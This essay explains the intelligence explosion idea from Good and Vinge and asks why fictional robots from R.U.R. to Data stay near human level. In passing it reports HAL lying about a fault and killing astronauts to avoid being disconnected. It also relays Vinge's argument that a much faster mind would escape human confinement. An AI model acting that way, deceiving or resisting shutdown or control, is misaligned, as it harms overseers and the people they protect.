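# Human-level machines in science fiction and the effect of the intelligence explosion idea

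## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, far past the human level, that would begin once machines could design better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The American mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge built on it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay on the point at which greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unpredictable to humans.

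The idea conflicts with much science fiction. Robots, androids and talking computers in novels and films are mostly about as clever as a person, and sometimes only as clever as a dog. They stay that way, usually without explanation, even in stories set centuries from now. These stories rest on the assumption that machine minds reach about our level and stop there, which can be called the human-level ceiling. Good and Vinge both gave reasons to expect machines to pass it.

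### Three levels of machine ability

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort machines into three levels, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does. Narrow AI performs a single function, such as playing chess, at human level or better, but cannot apply that skill to new goals. The middle level, which researchers now mostly call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a person can. The older name, human-level AI, suits fictional robots better because they share our limits as well as our abilities. A human-level AI can learn and do roughly what a person can across many fields, and falls short roughly where a person would.

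The top level is superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. Good called such a machine "ultraintelligent". According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted Good's idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, changed the term, and specified that the fields include social skills and general wisdom as well as science. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes among its definitions a scale by the philosopher David Chalmers that gives one measure of how far superintelligence surpasses humans. On that scale, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

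The middle level is the hardest of the three to define. A machine that matched people in every field would probably be vastly better than people in some of them, which is why *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) replaces "human-level" with "human-capable". Another definition calls a machine human-level if it competes with a person overall, even if it exceeds us in some skills and lacks others. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book, finds this too loose, since companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. Actual systems have been uneven in this way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall on a test framework covering ten areas of human thinking, and that its family of models did well in mathematics and badly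 in long-term memory. Engineers therefore seem unlikely to arrive at the robot of fiction, whose strengths and weaknesses are roughly those of a person, and even less likely to stop there.

### Good's argument

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places the lecture near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Good proposed a mechanism in an IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

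Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how that first machine might be built. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton "and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. Its builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

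The 1965 paper compresses all this into a few lines. Taken apart, they run as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
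5. Human intelligence would therefore fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the last step: the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The first step is a definition and doesn't establish that anyone will ever build such a machine. Good argued separately that it was possible, in response to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. The earliest direct attack on the human-level ceiling in Good's paper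 rests on this guess about cost.

The third step is stronger than it may look. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, it should be able to improve on its own design. One small weakness is that the definition compares the machine with any one person, while the machine would presumably be the work of thousands of people over decades. The fourth step has a larger weakness. No human designed the second machine, so being better than human designers no longer guarantees that the second machine can design a better third. Good never wrote this step out and used the word "unquestionably" instead.

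He considered some ways the process might fail. In a science fiction story he recalled, a machine declines to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. In the 1962 essay he also allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" below that of gifted people, in which case the great advances would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. He also suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, as overgrown companies do. An associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial mind for a very long time.

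Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by the end of the century. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on these dates, because it is about what happens after the first such machine exists.

### Vinge's version

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He quoted Good at length but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Good had written about a machine that engineers build on purpose, whereas Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large computer networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might also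 grow so close that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to raise human intellect.

The second and third routes don't require a standalone artificial mind. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and suspected that it was easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans and it should be simpler to build on a working mind than to understand one and make another. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

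Vinge expected much faster progress whichever route came first, and he explained why by comparing it to evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which works through trial and error in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run these mental trials at far higher speeds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals, and might create even more intelligent minds in even less time.

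It helps to distinguish the intelligence explosion from the technological singularity, though some authors treat them as one event. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define both as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more intelligent than biological humanity as a whole. The explosion is a process in which AI systems design systems that are better at designing AI. The singularity, in Vinge's sense, is a limit on how far ahead people can foresee, and it could arrive through biology without any machine redesigning itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity.

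### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is qualitatively better than a human one.

If a mind of the weak sort ran a million times faster than ours, it would live through about 2,700 years in one of our days. Vinge used the same factor to argue that people could not keep such a mind locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out over a few years. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take a little over five minutes of the masters' time.

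Before Vinge, Good had expected computers to reach a rate of electrical pulses about a million times the brain's. He added that the brain does an enormous number of things in parallel, so fast components alone do not make a fast mind. The example of the 2,700-year day therefore shows how much would follow if such a mind existed, but gives no reason to think that anyone can build one.

Running a mind faster does not necessarily make its thinking better. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He found it hard to describe strong superhumanity, but supposed that such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and exchange far more than speech can convey. He observed that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to rest on weak superhumanity, in which a human-level mind simply runs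 faster.

### Two arguments that people often run together

Good's argument relies on feedback, in which better designers build still better designers. The accelerating-progress argument reaches a similar conclusion from trends. It holds that technology, especially computing, improves at a rising pace, so machines will soon surpass us. This argument doesn't require machines that design machines, because human engineers could do all the work of bringing machines to our level and beyond.

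Vinge used the feedback to explain the runaway and the hardware trend to estimate dates. Because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The date predicted by the trend argument depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At a workshop in 1992 that Vinge describes, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority thought that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, so the computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in 20 years, in 2012, and the second in about 66 years, around 2058. Vinge acknowledged that matching the brain's hardware would not immediately produce a mind, because the software would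 probably take many false starts.

Either argument can also fail without the other. The hardware trend may level off while machines still get better at designing machines through cleverer methods. Or the trend may continue for decades and produce very powerful computers that never take over any of the design work. Machines may still surpass us in that case, but at the pace of human engineering.

### How fast the feedback runs

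Suppose a machine has just become able to redesign itself, and the first redesign takes two years. The table gives the year in which the machine finishes each redesign, under three assumptions about how long the later ones take.

| Redesign | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes as long as the last | Each takes twice as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3 | 4 | 6 |
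| 3rd | 3.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 4th | 3.75 | 8 | 30 |
| 5th | 3.875 | 10 | 62 |
| 10th | about a day and a half before the end of year 4 | 20 | 2,046 |

In the first case, the redesigns take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years. These times add up to 4, so infinitely many redesigns fit into four years. In the second, a new generation arrives every two years indefinitely. In the third, progress slows until a civilisation might wait a thousand years for the next model. The same machine, with the same ability to improve itself, can therefore produce an explosion or a near standstill, depending on how long each redesign takes relative to the one before.

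No real process could follow the first column to the end, because the twentieth redesign would have to take about two minutes, which is too little time to make the parts. But Good's conclusion requires only enough redesigns to leave human intelligence far behind before they stop getting faster.

The size of each improvement matters as much as its timing. If every redesign adds half as much ability as the one before, the gains also add up to a finite total. A first gain of 10 points on some scale would lead to a total gain of no more than 20 points, however many rounds followed. A quick series of redesigns could therefore end in a machine only modestly better than the first. These figures are illustrative and don't establish which case is real, but Good's argument assumes that redesigns do not start taking longer, or adding less, too soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, considers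 this the open question in Good's paragraph. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how fast intelligence grows when its gains are used to produce more intelligence.

### What a lasting human level requires

A single human-level robot in a distant century needs no special explanation. Vinge expected that a posthuman world, one that belongs to beings far beyond human ability, would still have plenty of uses for machines about as intelligent as us, much as we still use simple tools. A human-level ceiling that lasts for centuries is a broader claim, because it requires that no machine anywhere has gone well past us. Writers can set up a world like this in a few ways.

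A story's human-level machines may never help design better ones. This is hard to justify, because a human-level AI can do roughly what a person can, and some people design computers. The author has to explain why a robot can pilot a ship, fall in love and argue about ethics but cannot do an engineer's job. Vinge sketched a similar future, in which nobody manages to automate design work and hardware stops improving early in the 2000s, but its machines stall before they reach human level.

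Diminishing returns are a second possibility. The machines do redesign themselves, but each step takes more work or brings less improvement than the last, as in the third column of the table. The author then has to assume that the slowdown begins at about the human level and is severe enough to last through hundreds of years of effort.

A writer can also use a ban to explain why no intelligence explosion has happened, provided that the ban works. Vinge thought it would not, because advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A writer who relies on a ban has to explain who enforces it, across however many planets, and why no one has ever cheated successfully.

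The last possible explanation for machines staying near the human level in a story is a physical limit on intelligence. Physics may well impose one, but it would be a coincidence if it lay close to the human level. Good suggested in a note to his 1962 essay that our neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and our heads as large as they can be without making us top-heavy. The limit on head size would not apply to a computer, which can fill a building.

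## Why were older fictional robots about as clever as people or animals?

Older writers seldom used any of these explanations for their human-level robots. To see how close the best-known of these robots came to an intelligence explosion, it helps to put the same five questions to each of them:

1. Does the machine think faster than people?
2. Can anyone copy it?
3. Can it redesign itself?
4. Does its society use it to make better machines?
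5. Does its ability rise during the story?

Speed and copying would give a society many fast workers, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Good's feedback loop starts only if the machine redesigns itself or helps design other machines. If it does, the machine's ability should rise as the story goes on.

### Čapek's manufactured workers

The Czech playwright Karel Čapek made the word "robot" famous, though he credited his brother Josef with inventing it. It comes from *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed to their lords. *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 1921) is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers out of a substance resembling living tissue. The workers are flesh and blood, with brains made in a vat and nerves made in a spinning mill.

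The factory's director, Harry Domin, explains the design to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, the inventor, spent ten years trying to make a real human being, but the result lived for only three days. His nephew thought this ridiculous. He left out everything a worker does not need, such as happiness and playing the violin, on the principle that the best worker is the cheapest. The resulting robots have superhuman memories. Domin says they could repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word, but they "never think of anything new for themselves".

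*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923, English stage version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair) treats human-level intelligence as a product specification. Domin shows off two labourers as powerful as a small tractor and "guaranteed to have average intelligence". Young Rossum once tried to make "Super-Robots", but they were only giants, twelve feet tall, and their limbs kept snapping off.

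The factory's business manager says that the price of a robot has fallen from ten thousand dollars to a hundred and fifty in fifteen years, which means it has halved roughly every two and a half years. A similar rate of improvement in ability would support the accelerating-progress argument, but in the play all the progress goes into making robots cheaper.

Robots run the assembly lines in the play, according to the plot summary in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, and make fifteen thousand robots a day, but people design them. The only real change to the robots' minds comes from Dr Gall, the human head of the physiology department, who secretly alters the formula because Helena wants robots to be more like people. He gives a robot called Radius "the biggest brain in the world", and Helena puts him in charge of the library so that he can read everything. Radius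 decides that he wants to be the master of people, but he does not invent anything.

After the robots kill every human except a builder named Alquist, they find that they cannot make more robots because Helena has burned Rossum's formula. They order Alquist to rediscover it, and he can't. Čapek gave a reason, which most later writers left out, for why his robots don't surpass humans. Robots that never think of anything new cannot repeat what one eccentric scientist did, let alone improve on it. The play ends with two of Gall's altered robots falling in love, so the robots' ability does rise during the story, but only towards human level.

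### Asimov's robots and the Three Laws

Isaac Asimov began publishing robot stories in 1940, when he was tired of robots that turn on their makers. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot* (1982), he recalled starting to think of robots as industrial products that matter-of-fact engineers would build for particular jobs, with safety features.

The safety features became the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov first set out in full in "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

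In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually send a robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a pool in a place that is dangerous to robots. The order is weak, and Speedy's makers have strengthened his Third Law because he cost so much. At a certain distance from the pool, the urge to obey and the urge to survive cancel out, so Speedy runs around it in circles. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the First Law. Speedy is much faster and stronger than a person, but he gets stuck where a sensible person would have gone back to ask how badly the engineers needed the selenium.

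Other stories show the same mixture. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a robot hides among 62 others that look exactly like it, so the factory can evidently make identical robots in batches. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, says that any robot is physically, and to some extent mentally, superior to people, and that only the First Law makes it slavish.

Asimov's Three Laws don't limit a robot's intelligence. The Second Law would require a robot to design a better robot if a person told it to. Good's condition was that the first ultraintelligent machine should be docile, and Asimov's robots are very docile. Yet people in the stories rarely use them to design robots. The main exception is a set of stationary planning machines in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), whose designers used each brain to help calculate the next.

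Asimov did consider whether a made thing could surpass its maker. In "Reason" (1941), a robot on a space station refuses to believe that the two men there assembled it, because it takes as self-evident that no being can create another superior to itself. Good's argument requires the opposite. The joke of the story is that the men did assemble the robot, and it runs the station better than they could.

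Andrew, in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), is the robot who redesigns himself most thoroughly. He designs artificial organs and puts them into his body, and finally arranges an operation on his brain that will slowly kill him. He does this so that the law will accept him as human.

### HAL 9000

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Early in the film, a television interviewer says that HAL can reproduce most activities of the human brain with incalculably greater speed and reliability. HAL also plays chess and reads lips.

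HAL's judgement is much more like a person's. He is proud of his record, reports a fault that isn't there, and kills all but one of the astronauts after he learns that they may disconnect him. Boyd's *Hal, the Computer* attributes the murders to inner conflicts. In Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the conflict is between HAL's commitment to the truth and his orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew.

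Mission control has a twin of HAL on Earth that disagrees with him about the fault, but nobody in the film uses either computer to design a better one. HAL instead becomes less capable. USC's *2001* describes how the surviving astronaut switches off HAL's higher functions one by one until he reverts to a childlike state and recites lines from his first demonstration.

### What Good and Minsky told Kubrick

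Good published the intelligence explosion argument in 1965, the year filming of *2001* began, and he was one of the film's advisers. There is little evidence that he brought the argument to Kubrick. The University of St Andrews biography of Good mentions only that he advised Kubrick on the film. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise on scientific issues. The date and place look doubtful, because Kubrick made the film in England and had started shooting on 29 December 1965, according to the film website Scraps from the Loft. Neither biography reports what Good told Kubrick.

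The clearest trace of Good is in Clarke's novel. Clarke wrote that in the 1980s Minsky and Good had shown how neural networks could generate themselves under any learning program, so engineers could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. This idea concerns how to build HAL and doesn't imply that HAL would build anything better. Clarke came closer to Good's argument elsewhere in the same chapter, when he observed that breakthroughs in computing seemed to arrive every twenty years and that the thought of the next one already worried many people. Neither passage has a counterpart in the film.

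Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his work on the film *2001* in an interview recorded in January 2011. In the part titled *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001* (Web of Stories), he said Kubrick first came to him to find out about computer graphics, which he hoped to use for much of the film. Kubrick later decided that human animators did better work, and Minsky agreed. Kubrick also invited him to the studio and asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by the year 2001. Minsky remembered answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying. In another part, *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he said that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, and he knew little about HAL except that there would be an intelligent machine.

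The physicist Jeremy Bernstein gave a more encouraging account in his November 1966 profile of Kubrick for *The New Yorker*. The blog Afflictor quotes the passage about Minsky. Kubrick wanted to know whether the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001, and he "was pleased to find out that they were". Both accounts could be accurate if Kubrick asked about separate abilities, such as speech, without revealing that one machine would have them all. Minsky also gave his account 45 years later, when he knew how the real 2001 had turned out.

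The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minsky, Marvin* describes his role as advising on the plausibility of a talking, sentient computer. Stork, who edited a book comparing HAL with real computers, writes that Kubrick asked Minsky countless questions about what computers might be able to do 33 years later. The film-makers also worked on the ship's computer themselves. According to Museum of the Moving Image's *The Design of HAL 9000*, Con Pederson, one of the effects specialists, sent Kubrick a message in 1965 about the design of the computer, then named Athena. On this evidence, Minsky helped with what a computer of 2001 might plausibly do, and Kubrick and Clarke seem to have decided how clever HAL should be and what he should be like.

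### Data

Data, an android officer on a starship in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is very strong and forgets nothing. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), he gives his speed as sixty trillion operations per second, which a single video game graphics card can now exceed. He is baffled by jokes and small talk. In the first episode, he tells a fellow officer that he is superior to people in many ways but "would gladly give it up to be human".

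Data's society cannot copy him because his inventor kept the method secret. In the episode "The Measure of a Man", a scientist wants to take Data apart to build many more like him, rather than a better version, and a hearing decides that Data may refuse.

In "The Offspring" (1990), Data builds a daughter, Lal, and transfers his own programming to her. She soon surpasses him, which makes this one of the few older stories in which a machine designs a better machine. But her advantages are that she can use contractions, which Data can't, and can feel fear and love. Her brain fails soon afterwards, and Data does not try again.

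In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), a stranger case, the ship's engineer asks the ship's computer to create a fictional opponent who can defeat Data, and it immediately produces a self-aware Professor Moriarty. The crew now knows that the computer can make a mind with a specified level of ability, but nobody asks it to make an engineer.

| Question | *R.U.R.* | Asimov's individual robots | HAL | Data |
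|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it think faster than people? | Unclear, but it remembers far more | Yes, in calculation and reflexes | Yes | Yes |
| Can anyone copy it? | The factory makes 15,000 robots a day, but each has to learn its skills | The factory makes identical batches | Yes, there is a twin on Earth | His society can't, and he manages it once, in part |
| Can it redesign itself? | No | Rarely, and Andrew does it to become human | Not in the film | He adds to his own programs, mostly to be more like people |
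| Does its society use it to make better machines? | No, robots only do the factory work | Hardly ever, apart from the planning machines | Not in the film | No |
| Does its ability rise? | Yes, towards human feeling | Mostly not | No, it falls | Yes, mostly in social skills and emotion |

The writers gave their machines great speed, strength, memory and numbers, but rarely let them do engineering, the one job that would matter to Good's argument. The machines that do improve generally become more like people.

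The human-level ceiling is also a much bigger assumption in some of these stories than in others. *2001* takes place 33 years after its release, and HAL belongs to the latest generation of computers, so the film leaves open how far machines will eventually advance. The robots of *R.U.R.* end their world within a few decades. But Data is still a marvel in the 2360s, when people have had computers for four centuries.

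### Robots at the level of animals

Some film robots seem more like pets. In *Silent Running* (1972), three small drones help a botanist look after the last forests from Earth, which are growing in domes on a spaceship. The drones waddle, cannot speak, and seem to become attached to the botanist, who names them Huey, Dewey and Louie.

The drones are cleverer than they look. They operate on the botanist's injured leg, learn to plant trees, and beat him at poker. R2-D2, the barrel-shaped robot of *Star Wars* (1977), is also cleverer than he looks. He repairs spacecraft in flight, communicates with the enemy's computers, and tricks his new owner into removing the device that keeps him from running away. Audiences tend to compare him to a loyal dog, though no dog could do any of this. These robots seem like animals mostly because they are small and cannot talk, so the audience has to guess their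 thoughts from sounds and movements, as people do with pets.

Animal-like robots are therefore poor evidence that writers expected machines to get no smarter than a dog, though they are better evidence of what audiences find lovable.

### Servants, slaves and outsiders

One explanation for human-level robots in fiction is that they stand for people. *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a film in which people keep robots as household slaves and the hero has to overcome his prejudice against them. On this reading, the film is about how humans treat other humans, and the robots represent the underprivileged.

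If older robot stories were about slavery, that would explain why their robots were about as clever as people. A story about slavery depends on the slave being the master's equal, because the wrong is treating an equal as property. If the robot were as far above us as we are above mice, the audience would start to worry about the master. Superhuman strength and memory weaken the comparison less, since an owner would pay for them.

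Several of the works directly link their robots to slaves or peasants. Čapek took the word "robot" from the Czech word for forced labour, and Helena first comes to the factory on behalf of a league that wants to free the robots. In "Runaround", one of the engineers says that the makers of the first talking robots built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them. In "The Measure of a Man", a friend of the captain points out that an army of Datas would be a race of disposable people, and the captain realises that she means slavery. The episode's writer, Melinda Snodgrass, had been a lawyer and has said that she drew on the Dred Scott case, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that an enslaved man could not sue for his freedom. George Lucas based R2-D2 and his companion C-3PO on two squabbling peasants in Akira Kurosawa's film *The Hidden Fortress* (1958).

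HAL fits less well. He takes orders, but the astronauts treat him as a member of the crew, and he doesn't obviously represent any group of people.

### What drama and actors need

In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues more broadly that science fiction tells dramas for a human audience and is not a form of technology assessment. Writers often make AI humanlike or autonomous because the drama needs it, whatever the real technology can do. She treats fictional AI as a dramatic device and a metaphor for the human condition and for political questions. In an earlier note, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she interprets *Ex Machina* (2014), a film about a robot in the form of a young woman, as being about suppression and deception in a male-dominated world.

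Stage and screen add a practical constraint, because somebody has to play the robot. When *R.U.R.* was staged in 1921, only a human actor could play a robot that walked and took dictation. In *Star Trek*, the actor Brent Spiner played Data in make-up. Even the drones in *Silent Running* were played by performers without legs, who walked on their hands inside the costumes.

Human actors playing robots can only be part of the explanation, since Asimov wrote for print and HAL appears on screen as little more than a red lens and a voice. For Asimov, plot probably mattered more. Many of his robot stories are puzzles in which a robot behaves strangely and a human expert, such as Susan Calvin, works out why. She could not do this if the robot could outthink her as easily as she could outthink a dog.

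A story can also have drama with a machine that is not at the human level. Hermann, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, notes that the genre often shows AI as an all-powerful threat, a humanlike one, or both. Her example is the *Terminator* films, in which a computer system called Skynet rules the future and tries to exterminate humanity. Skynet stays mostly out of sight, though, and the characters fight the man-shaped machines it sends. So drama seems to require a character on something like a human scale, but there can still be a greater mind in the background. Asimov's robot stories and *Star Trek* seldom had a machine in that background role.

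### A mind that comes with the machine

According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, early writers also tended to assume that intelligence would naturally follow once somebody had solved the engineering problems of building a robot or computer. Its example is the Games Machine in A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, which first appeared in 1945. The machine assesses applicants and assigns careers, and it simply has a mind and a will of its own. A portable lie detector in the same book apparently does too.

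Later writers replaced this with the idea that a mind appears when a system becomes complex enough. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep extending a computer so that it can do more jobs, until it becomes conscious. Few novels give a detailed theory of how this happens. Čapek made fun of the problem before most of these writers faced it. Domin says that a new robot needs time because something inside it "needs to grow or something", and admits that he doesn't understand the science.

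If a machine's mind appears in a story without explanation, the author has no theory of what produced it and so no idea of what would produce more of it. The obvious model is the human mind, the only such mind anyone has met. This seems a plausible reason for fictional machines to start out with human curiosity, pride or loneliness. But it doesn't explain why they stay at about the human level, because if adding parts to Heinlein's computer woke it up, adding more might be expected to change it further.

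### The aims of AI research

Writers may have taken the human level from scientists. Alan Turing's test of 1950 asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and in Clarke's novel HAL can pass it easily. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Yee (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, a review of Stork's book, credits Clarke and Kubrick with a serious effort to predict the future and attributes their mistakes about AI more to the field's failed predictions than to their own errors. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, is harsher and writes that a narrative spun by AI scientists seduced Kubrick. Bernstein's report that Kubrick was pleased fits this account better than Minsky's recollection of doubting that computers would understand what they said.

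This can't be the general explanation, because AI research got its name and its first conference in 1956. By then, *R.U.R.* was 35 years old and Asimov had published most of his best-known robot stories. The explanation could still apply to HAL and Data, which came later.

Even there, this explanation is only partial, because some of the scientists did not think machines would stop at our level. Minsky wrote in *Scientific American* in September 1966, while *2001* was still in production, that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity to improve themselves. Both AI advisers Clarke named in his novel had therefore argued in print for something like an intelligence explosion before the film came out. They saw human-level intelligence as a stage that machines would pass through, and the film-makers created a character at that stage.

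### A metaphor is not a forecast

All this may give the writers too much credit or blame as forecasters. If Data is a way of asking who counts as a person, his intelligence reflects no view about real machines, so it makes no sense to call it a mistake.

In 1923, replying to a London debate about his play R.U.R., Karel Čapek wrote that he had been much more interested in men than in robots. By 1935 he was annoyed that the world had turned his creatures into things of metal and cogwheels. He wrote in a newspaper that he rejected with horror the idea that such contraptions could ever replace people, or awaken to love or rebellion. It would be wrong to count him among those who predicted that machines would reach the human level and stay there, because he didn't think they would reach it.

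An author can evidently expect superintelligence and still write a human-level machine. Clarke wrote in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that "the tool we have invented is our successor", but six years later he and Kubrick created HAL, a computer that has a nervous breakdown.

The objection that these robots are metaphors for people is a strong reason not to infer writers' beliefs from their characters, but it is a weaker defence of the settings. Asimov wanted his robots to be plausible products of engineering, and Kubrick consulted experts on what computers would do. *Star Trek* is less of a forecast than *2001*, but its writers did give the 24th century other consequences of technical progress, from faster-than-light travel to machines that make food from energy. The metaphor explains why Data has to be like us, but not why nobody in such an advanced period has built anything much cleverer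 than he is. Most likely, the writers didn't need to think about this because the stories worked without an explanation.

Asimov eventually supplied one. Late in his career, he joined his robot stories to his novels about a galactic empire, so one of his robots, Daneel Olivaw, had to live for some twenty thousand years. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel explains that he has replaced his brain five times, each time with a larger and more complex one, and that his powers have grown far beyond a person's. But the more complex the brain, the sooner it wears out. His first lasted more than ten thousand years, and the latest is failing after six hundred.

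## Which early stories imagined machines far beyond us?

Daneel grew far beyond people only in Asimov's late novels, but Asimov had written about machines of that kind as early as 1950, and other writers had done so before him. The human-level ceiling was a habit with some famous exceptions. To judge how much they count against it, it helps to separate three ideas:

- **Surpassing us.** The machine thinks far better than the best human minds, however it came to do so.
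- **Self-improvement.** The machine improves itself or designs a better successor.
- **Speeding up.** Each improvement comes sooner than the last, or adds more.

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that surpasses us, improves itself, and does so at an accelerating pace. These can occur separately. People might build a machine that surpasses us but never improves. A machine might also improve itself at a slow, steady rate for a million years. Progress can even speed up while human engineers do all the work, as in the accelerating-progress argument.

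### Butler's warning

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), the narrator finds a hidden country where a treatise called *The Book of the Machines* has persuaded people to destroy most of their machines. Its author admits that machines have little consciousness now, but points out that molluscs don't have much either. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and notes that machines have made enormous strides in only the last thousand. Since the world may last another twenty million years, he thinks it safer to stop them early. After arguing for several years about the cutoff, the Erewhonians scrapped every invention of the previous 271 years.

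The treatise answers the obvious objection that machines cannot breed by comparing them to red clover. Clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, just as machines need people, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

People make all the improvements to the machines in *Erewhon*. Butler had said the same in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 article that Muehlhauser places first in his timeline. There he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and called for war to the death against every machine. Butler only predicts that machines will surpass us. His machines advance quickly compared with animals, but none of them designs another.

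### An intelligence explosion in 1932

*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story published in the magazine *Amazing Stories*, came much closer to Good's argument. It is set in 2538, when two million people live at leisure on what machines produce. Roal, a human scientist, says the machines are already "far more intelligent" than people, although people still reach some conclusions faster by intuition.

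Aliens then attack with rays that kill everything alive but leave machines unharmed. In a day, the machines build a new kind of brain, F-1, and fill it with the knowledge of all the scientific machines. F-1 asks Roal what he is thinking, follows his half-logical idea about the hydrogen atom, and at once builds F-2, burning out its own generators in the process. F-2 is half Roal's size, has unlimited memory, and can draw energy from the annihilation of matter. It decides that F-1 is not worth repairing and dissolves it.

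F-2 makes more machines of its own type. It then builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to create minds of pure force. The first attacks F-2, which destroys it and tries again. The second doubles in width within moments, flies into space, and frightens off the alien fleet by turning the flagship inside out without breaking anything.

The story contains all three ideas. Humans and their machines took six centuries to reach F-1, and the next two generations follow within about two days. Roal explains the difference in pace much as Vinge would 61 years later, by comparing the machines' overnight advances with the thousands of years living things need to change.

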